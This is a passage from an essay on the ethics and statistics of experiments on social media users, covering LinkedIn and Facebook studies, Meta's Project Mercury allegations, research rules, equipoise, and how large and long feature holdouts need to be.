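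Suppose LinkedIn had given one group of 10 million people better contact suggestions than another group of the same size, and 3.1% of the first group but 3.0% of the second had found a job through a new contact. The second group would have missed out on 10,000 jobs, though nobody could say which of its members would have got them. That figure probably overstates the total loss, because some vacancies filled by the first group would otherwise have gone to the second. For the same reason, giving everyone the better suggestions might create far fewer than 10,000 extra jobs.

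LinkedIn also had no neutral set of suggestions to show instead. If nobody knew beforehand which set was better, showing everyone the same one could have given all 20 million people the worse set.

### Whether an untested launch is any better

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and legal scholar, argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that a company that gives everyone a new feature exposes people to unknown effects without asking them, just as a company running a test does. She considers the launch an experiment too, but an uninformative one because it has no comparison group. She uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to worry about the test but accept the untested launch.

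Critics object that users cannot consent to something they have not been told about. Meyer's argument defends randomisation better than it defends secrecy, since a company can randomise a feature and still tell people afterwards. The argument also works best when the company would otherwise have launched one of the versions. LinkedIn had to choose which people to suggest, and Facebook had to choose how to rank posts. Kramer and colleagues describe their study as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, but Facebook seems unlikely to have been planning to launch a feed that left out up to 90% of positive posts.

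In *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people judge an experiment more harshly than the policies it compares. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on all doctors' badges, others that the director would put them on posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to doctors using one or the other and compare the results. People often called the experiment inappropriate even though they accepted either policy for everyone. Better-educated participants and relevant professionals objected just as much.

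In *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the result could be an artefact of averaging. Suppose two people each rate the policies from 1 to 5 and judge an experiment by whichever of its two policies they like less.

| Rating | Badges | Posters | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

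The experiment gets a lower average rating than either policy, although neither person objects to experiments as such. Meyer and colleagues compared averages from different groups of people, which cannot rule this out.

*Critical Condition* (2020), by the same three critics, reports six studies of how people judge company experiments. People who accepted all the policies in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or lacked consent. Those who disliked a policy disliked an experiment containing it somewhat less than the policy itself.

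Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues answered the averaging objection by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020) reports five such studies with 1,955 participants. Many people disapproved of the experiment despite approving of both policies, so averaging does not explain the whole effect. The size of the effect remains in dispute. In *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize* (2023), Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis also question how widely it applies.

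Some people object to randomisation itself, but this probably explains only part of the anger at Facebook. Many users might have been just as angry if Facebook had hidden cheerful posts from everyone. These surveys also don't show whether a company owes its users an explanation.

### Project Mercury

The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports that in 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effect of deactivating Facebook, in a study called Project Mercury. Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025) says the project also covered Instagram. People who deactivate Facebook know they have done so, and the dispute is about what Meta did with the results. The allegation that Meta buried them comes from a court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm representing American school districts that are suing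 Meta and other platforms. According to internal documents cited in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring themselves against others).

The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee compared keeping quiet about the findings to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. According to the filing, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

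Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), he described the study as a pilot for a larger project and said it had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. Fast Company reports that he said Meta was disappointed because the study failed to overcome "expectation effects".

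That is a fair objection to this study and to other deactivation studies. But the pattern Stone describes has two possible explanations. People may have felt better because they expected to, or those whom Facebook made unhappy may already have known it from experience. Meta could have investigated this by randomly giving participants a favourable or an unfavourable article about social media before the break. If the benefit of the break had depended strongly on the article, expectations would have been a likely cause.

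Outsiders cannot judge the study's quality because the press accounts do not give its sample size or effect sizes, or explain how Meta chose who would stop using Facebook. If people volunteered for the break and Meta had no randomised control group, calling the result "causal" would be unjustified. Published experiments that randomly assigned people to deactivate their accounts found small improvements in the same direction, and the researchers left readers to judge how much of the improvement came from participants' expectations.

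Companies often abandon unpromising pilots, so ending the project does not by itself prove concealment. But selective publication distorts the evidence. Suppose a company runs five equally large experiments and finds that leaving its platform improves wellbeing by 0, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations, an average of 0.05. If the company publishes only the two smallest results, the published average will be 0.015, even if both studies are faultless.

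A senior data analyst at Meta has defended keeping such research private. He told a Tennessee jury that an earlier leak had shown him how easily people misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. His concern is reasonable, particularly for leaked slides that don't explain the method. Publishing the full design and data would reduce that risk and let other researchers correct misreadings.

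### What the courts have decided

No court seems to have ruled on whether Project Mercury was sound or whether Meta wrongly concealed it. Meta asked the court to strike the underlying documents from the record, though Stone said the company objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide a related case, brought by 29 states, in Meta's favour without a trial (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Meta had denied that its platforms were addictive, and argued that these denials could not be false because social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis. The judge held that a jury could reasonably find the denials false, and cited internal documents such as a 2019 presentation describing addiction as common on Instagram. She also refused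 to seal material cited in the order merely because a party called it confidential or proprietary.

The jury never decided the question. On 26 August 2026 the judge approved a settlement under which Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, 2026). The settlement leaves the school districts' claims unresolved.

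NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the settlement bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and gives an independent auditor extensive access to information. The auditor will also publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton. Neither account mentions a requirement to publish internal experiments, so Meta could still keep the results of a future study like Project Mercury private.

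### Which rules bind companies

The Common Rule covers research that participating US federal agencies conduct or pay for. Universities depend on federal money and often apply similar standards to their other research. A company that pays for its own experiment usually doesn't have to follow the Common Rule.

| Source of rules | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Binds federally funded research | Binds federally funded research only |
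| US rules on trials of drugs and medical devices | Bind | Bind, whoever pays |
| Privacy and consumer-protection law | Applies to much of their work | Applies |
| Journals' ethics policies | Apply to work they want to publish | Apply to work they want to publish |

Some states go further than the federal Common Rule. Maryland extends the rule's standards to all research on people in the state, and in 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that the state's law covered Facebook's experiments. A company can face penalties under privacy and consumer-protection laws for misusing data or deceiving people, but those laws do not generally require it to ask users before each product test.

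The Common Rule lets an ethics board waive advance consent if the risk is minimal, the researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants more information afterwards. A board might therefore have approved Facebook's experiment on condition that Facebook told people about it afterwards.

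Journals can impose these standards only on companies that want to publish. Facebook and LinkedIn drew criticism partly because their researchers published what they had done. A company that runs the same experiment without disclosing it avoids both the journals' rules and public anger.

### What it costs to ask first

Researchers who want consent can pay volunteers, recruit people to install a browser extension that records or alters what they see, or ask users in advance for general permission to include them in experiments. The first two usually produce much smaller samples. With n people in each of two equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about

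smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

The table applies this formula to samples from social media experiments, as if the researchers had split each sample evenly into two groups and made no statistical adjustments.

| How people came to take part | Total sample | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook did not ask them (one of the two emotion experiments) | 310,000 | 0.01 |
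| They volunteered for the 2020 election experiment | 40,000 | 0.03 |
| A survey company paid them to change feeds on X | 4,965 | 0.08 |
| They also ran a browser extension on X | 599 | 0.23 |

None of the three samples of people who agreed to take part would have reliably detected effects as small as those Facebook found, which were 0.02 or less. That matters little if such small effects are unimportant. An experiment on polarisation or wellbeing can be useful with a few thousand people.

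A larger sample does not make volunteers more representative. Suppose 10% of users would join a study, and a chronological feed would save them 6 minutes a day but save everyone else only 1. The study would find an effect of 6 minutes however many volunteers it recruited, while the average over all users is 1.5. Paying volunteers attracts some people who are not interested in the subject, but probably also those with more time or less money.

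Browser extensions let researchers study a platform without its permission, so they can publish results it might dislike. The extensions record what people see instead of relying on their memory. But they usually work only on computers, which excludes people who use the platform only on their phones, and some people are more willing than others to install one. They also leave the platform's recommender in place, so researchers cannot use them to freeze personalisation or train a separate model for each group.

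General consent could preserve much more of the sample. A platform would ask every user whether it could occasionally include them in experiments, explain what kinds of change to expect, and promise to publish the results. Users could refuse and still use the service, which Facebook's Data Use Policy did not allow. If 20% of 100 million users agreed, the platform could draw on 20 million people. Those who agreed might be more trusting than other users, but the platform could at least check whether the two groups had used the service differently before the experiment.

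Asking at sign-up would also bring in people who had not yet been exposed to the platform's algorithm. The platform could withhold the details until the end, so participants would not know whether their feed was the unusual one. That would reduce the expectation effects Stone complained of, which detailed consent beforehand can make worse.

Agreeing to unspecified experiments may barely count as consent if the permission covers anything the company might try. A platform could address much of this problem by excluding changes meant to make people feel worse, having an outside board review the rest, and letting people leave at any time. Under those terms, LinkedIn could probably have run its experiments, but Facebook would have needed specific permission to hide cheerful posts.

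## How many users may go without a feature, and for how long

People who agree to take part in experiments can still expect fair treatment. If a company with 100 million users withholds a feature from 1% of them, a million people go without it, perhaps for years. Doctors have long argued about when they may leave a control group untreated, and their rules are a useful starting point, although they don't fit platforms perfectly.

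### Equipoise

If doctors run a trial comparing treatments A and B when they know that B is better, they are giving the patients on A worse care to collect data. Medical ethics therefore usually requires equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of equipoise. In theoretical equipoise, the evidence for treatments A and B is exactly balanced. Even a hunch or the first few results can upset that balance, so few trials could start under this standard and fewer could finish. In clinical equipoise, expert doctors disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who strongly prefers B can still run the trial, because competent colleagues would choose A. Freedman adds that the trial must be good enough for a successful result to settle the disagreement.

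London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023) say in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* that at least a "reasonable minority" of informed experts must favour each treatment. If 80 of 100 experts prefer treatment B and 20 prefer treatment A, a trial may still be fair. But if good evidence has already convinced everyone that A and B are about equally good, a trial would waste resources, even though it would hurt nobody.

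The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024, sets conditions for leaving people untreated. Researchers must normally compare a new treatment with the best proven one. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. If one does exist, they need compelling scientific reasons to withhold it, and withholding it must not add to participants' risk of serious or irreversible harm.

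### How far the rules carry over

The Declaration covers medical research, so it does not bind a company testing a feed. Some ethicists also reject equipoise within medicine. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* recounts Franklin Miller and Howard Brody's objection that researchers do not owe participants what doctors owe their patients. This objection applies even more to platforms, which are less like doctors than medical researchers are.

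But the case for equipoise does not depend only on a doctor's duties. London and colleagues say that researchers who know, or have credible reason to believe, that something is worse than another available option must not expose anyone to it. A company breaks this rule if it switches off a filter it knows to be effective against abuse.

It is harder to say whose uncertainty should count. Doctors outside a drug trial can read the evidence and disagree with the people running it. On a platform, the people who know most about a feature usually work for the company that profits from it, and the company can prolong the uncertainty by not studying the feature or not publishing the results.

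Companies can also have a strong interest in which version users get. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a former Meta data scientist told a jury that core metrics were the reason the company rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. Nearly all teenagers therefore went without the reminder. Rules about control groups would not have helped them, because leaving a default unchanged doesn't count as an experiment.

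In a drug trial, people usually worry that the control group will miss a benefit. On a platform, the feature may be harmful, in which case users in the holdout are better off than everyone else. Whether a holdout is acceptable therefore depends heavily on which feature the company withholds.

### Withholding a convenience

Conveniences, such as better song recommendations or a new button, are the easiest features to justify withholding. Many new features turn out to be useless, so it is often unclear whether the holdout group is missing anything, and a slightly worse service rarely does serious harm.

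The doubt may disappear once the feature proves popular, and equipoise would then require the company to give the holdout group the feature. The Declaration's test is more helpful because it allows an untreated group to continue for a good scientific reason if its members face no risk of serious harm. But a feature that is a convenience for most people may be essential to others, so a company testing automatic captions should not withhold them from deaf users.

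### Withholding a protection

Switching off a filter for abuse or self-harm content is much harder to justify. If the filter works, users in the holdout face a serious risk, which the company could easily have prevented.

According to its *Integrity holdouts* statement, Meta leaves a small subset of rule-breaking content in place for up to seven days to compare it with content it acted on immediately. It never delays action on severe violations, such as images of child exploitation. The statement, which Meta updated in March 2026, does not give the number of posts or specify whether self-harm content counts as severe.

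A week may be long enough for a post to get most of its views. This kind of holdout also selects posts rather than people, so anyone might see a held-out post, including people the company would have excluded from an experiment on users.

Facebook has also withheld protections from some users. Sigerson and colleagues, drawing partly on an internal company document from 2019, describe a "minimal integrity holdout", a random group whose feeds used fewer signals of post quality. Switching off the signals for clickbait and "ads farms" had the biggest effects. After a month, users in the holdout were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts displayed to them), but after two years they were less active than other users.

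Without this holdout, Facebook might have concluded that the signals reduced activity, and might have weakened them for everyone. But the holdout group had poorer protection for two years. The results also cover only how much people used Facebook, not whether the extra clickbait misled or upset anyone.

Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, relays a more serious allegation, reported by Bloomberg, that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure engagement. The group reportedly included a teenager who died. While the document behind the allegation remains sealed, outsiders cannot check this account or judge whether the change could have helped that teenager.

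A company can often study a protection without removing it. It could keep the existing filter for everyone and add a new one for a random half of users, so that nobody has less protection than before. Experts might reasonably disagree about the new filter because it could also hide helpful posts by people recovering from self-harm.

The company could study a filter already in use by randomising only borderline posts. Suppose the filter scores posts from 0 to 100 and hides those above 80. If reviewers disagree about whether posts scoring between 75 and 85 break the rules, the company could hide a random half of those posts and keep hiding everything above 85. But it would learn little about the filter's effect on the worst posts.

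Some users need protection even when experts disagree about the average effect. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* makes a similar point about medicine, where equipoise is necessary but not sufficient to justify a trial because doctors also owe each patient a duty of care. A platform could give the full filter to anyone who starts searching for self-harm content, but it should still analyse them in their original group so that the groups remain comparable.

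### Keeping people away from a possibly harmful feed

Withholding a ranked feed could protect the holdout group if the feed is harmful, but the group might also miss things, such as posts from friends that a chronological feed buries. Experts disagree about how harmful these feeds are, so an experiment can satisfy equipoise, the requirement that experts be uncertain which group will fare better.

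The experiment's result must also be able either to change the company's decision about the feed or to be published for others to act on. Otherwise, the holdout's members give up the feature for nothing. *Meta shut down an internal study* (Jacobs) reports that school districts suing Meta allege it often blocked internal tests of more restrictive features over concerns about user growth. Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account. The underlying documents were not public in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

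Researchers can stop a drug trial that shows a clear benefit and give the drug to the control group. If a holdout shows that a feed is harmful, the company should instead change the feed for everyone who isn't in the holdout. That could cost it a lot of money, so people outside the company should decide when the evidence is strong enough.

### The smallest useful holdout

Suppose that 20% of the holdout does something, such as clicking on a political video in a given week, and that the company compares this with the share among its other users. If there are so many other users that chance hardly affects their average, the holdout needs

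n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people. Here p is the share of the holdout that does it, and d is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. For a difference of 1 percentage point,

n = 7.84 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 12,500

For a difference of 0.2 points, n is about 314,000. That is a fifth of a 1-point difference, so the holdout has to be 25 times as large.

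The last column of the table applies if the behaviour is a harm, such as receiving abuse, and the missing feature would have reduced it by the amount in the first column.

| Difference to detect | People held out | Share of 100 million users | Extra people harmed in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,100 | 0.003% | 63 |
| 1 point | 12,500 | 0.013% | 125 |
| 0.5 points | 50,200 | 0.05% | 251 |
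| 0.2 points | 314,000 | 0.31% | 627 |
| 0.1 points | 1.25 million | 1.25% | 1,254 |

Detecting a smaller harm means that more people suffer it, because the holdout has to grow faster than the harm shrinks. But if the company dropped the feature without testing it, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would affect 200,000 of its 100 million users. This is a good argument for testing when nobody knows whether the feature helps, but it does not justify withholding a protection that the company already knows works.

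The company should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would change its decision, and hold out no more people than it needs to detect a difference of that size. On the platform in the table, a 10% holdout could detect a difference of about 0.04 points, which is probably smaller than most decisions require.

These figures are minimums. In a post-period comparison, some treated users also have to switch to the common menu. If the two groups are the same size, each needs about 25,600 people to detect a difference of 1 point, or 630,000 to detect 0.2 points. For a survey with the 3.1% response rate of Facebook's ad-free group, the company would have to contact about 400,000 people to get 12,500 answers.

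### Why a longer experiment cannot replace a larger one

A company might hope to hold out fewer people by keeping them out for longer. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, show why this often gains little precision. If an experiment follows the same users for T days,

width of confidence interval after T days ÷ width after one day ≈ √(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

where ρ is the correlation between a user's behaviour on different days. If people behave much the same every day, another day with the same people adds little information.

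Across 500 YouTube experiments, running for 14 days instead of one narrowed the confidence interval for the number of daily users by an average of only 24%. This implies that ρ, the correlation between the same user's results on different days, is about 0.55, so even an endless experiment would narrow the interval by only about 26%. Doubling the number of users would narrow it by 29%. Data from before the experiment can also help, but none exists for users whom the company assigned at sign-up to go without the feature.

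The formula assumes that the treatment's effect stays the same over time, but in a study of induced preferences the effect may take years to develop. Such a study must run long enough for people's tastes to change and include enough people to measure the change.

### When to stop

Under Freedman's rule, a trial should stop once the evidence would convince any open-minded expert, even if that is well before the planned end. But checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If a company tests for a difference five times at the 5% level and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference that does not exist rises to about 14%. The company can keep that chance at 5% by requiring a P value below about 0.016 at each check.

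A company could end a holdout on relatively weak evidence if its members seem to be suffering serious harm, because a false alarm would mean losing some data. It should require stronger evidence before ending the holdout on the grounds that the feature looks successful.

A rule for ending a holdout early should be based on harms such as reports of abuse, and slower outcomes should be judged at the planned end. If Facebook had ended its minimal integrity holdout as soon as activity changed, it might have stopped after a month with the wrong conclusion about the long run.

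In many medical trials, an independent committee monitors the results and the researchers do not see them. Freedman thinks this keeps the trial free of bias but does not release doctors from their duty to find out what would help their patients. For a platform, the committee's independence is probably more valuable than keeping the results from the researchers, as long as the committee can end the experiment without the company's agreement.

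### What rotation destroys

A company can rotate users through the holdout instead of keeping the same people in it for years. This spreads the burden and can make estimates more precise. Li and Yu calculate that with new, independent users every day, the confidence interval would narrow by 73% over 14 days. They also mention that moving people in and out of an experiment may disorient them.

But rotating the holdout leaves no group that goes without the feature throughout. Suppose a company holds out 5% of its users each month, choosing people who have not yet had a turn. After 20 months, everyone has spent one month without the feature and 19 with it. Each month's comparison is then only a withdrawal design, which takes the feature away from people who have already used it and so largely misses induced tastes.

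A compromise is to fill the holdout only with new accounts and give each one the feature after two years. The group would always include people who had never had the feature in that app, but the company could not measure effects that take five years to appear. Newcomers may also respond differently from people who joined a decade ago.

When the company releases people from a holdout, it should tell them that they were in one, what it withheld and what it learned. It would never release members of a permanent holdout, so they need a general explanation when they join and regular reports of the results.

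### Children, and the last people without a history

Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers may include people who cannot consent only if the research is likely to benefit them or involves minimal risk and burden. If platforms followed the same rule for children, they could withhold a minor convenience but not a protection against abuse. They could also keep some children off a feed that is probably harmful, if a parent permits it and the child agrees.

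Excluding all children from holdouts could eventually leave almost no adults who can show what people would want if they had never used a ranked feed. Most adults who use social media have already used ranked feeds, and opening a new account does not erase that history. The people most likely to have no such history are children opening their first account. If they all get ranked feeds, they will have that history too by the time they are old enough to join a holdout.

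Once a platform has given everyone the ranked feed, it cannot recreate a never-treated group from its existing users. People who stop using the feed may lose some of the tastes it gave them, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of that influence remains.

### Whether to keep a small permanent group

The main argument for a permanent group is that a company can end it at any time but cannot restart it. Researchers could also use the group to answer questions that nobody thought to ask when it began. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for learning about long-term effects, and their workshop participants thought even a few such experiments were very valuable.

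Critics can object that it is unfair to give a few people a worse service for years so that others can learn from them. That objection is a good reason to let holdout members leave whenever they like, pay them, and give them every safety improvement. It is less clear that a chronological feed is worse, since participants in Milli and colleagues' study only slightly preferred ranked tweets.

If members can leave the holdout, those who stay may be the ones who like chronological feeds. The company can reduce this problem by recruiting people willing to have either feed, then randomly assigning them. It should offer both groups the same payment and keep following those who leave. The results would still apply only to the kind of people who volunteer.

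A permanent holdout group also becomes less useful as members leave, use ranked feeds in other apps and read posts written to suit the ranking. Finding no difference would therefore not prove that ranking had left people's tastes unchanged. A clear difference would still be informative, because it would have appeared despite these problems.

There is a good case for withholding personalised ranking from a small group of consenting adults, but a poor one for permanently withholding a protection. If half the members stayed for five years, a company would need to start with about 51,000 people in each group to detect a 1-point difference between the groups' choices from the same menu. On a platform with 100 million users, about one in 2,000 would go without personalised ranking.
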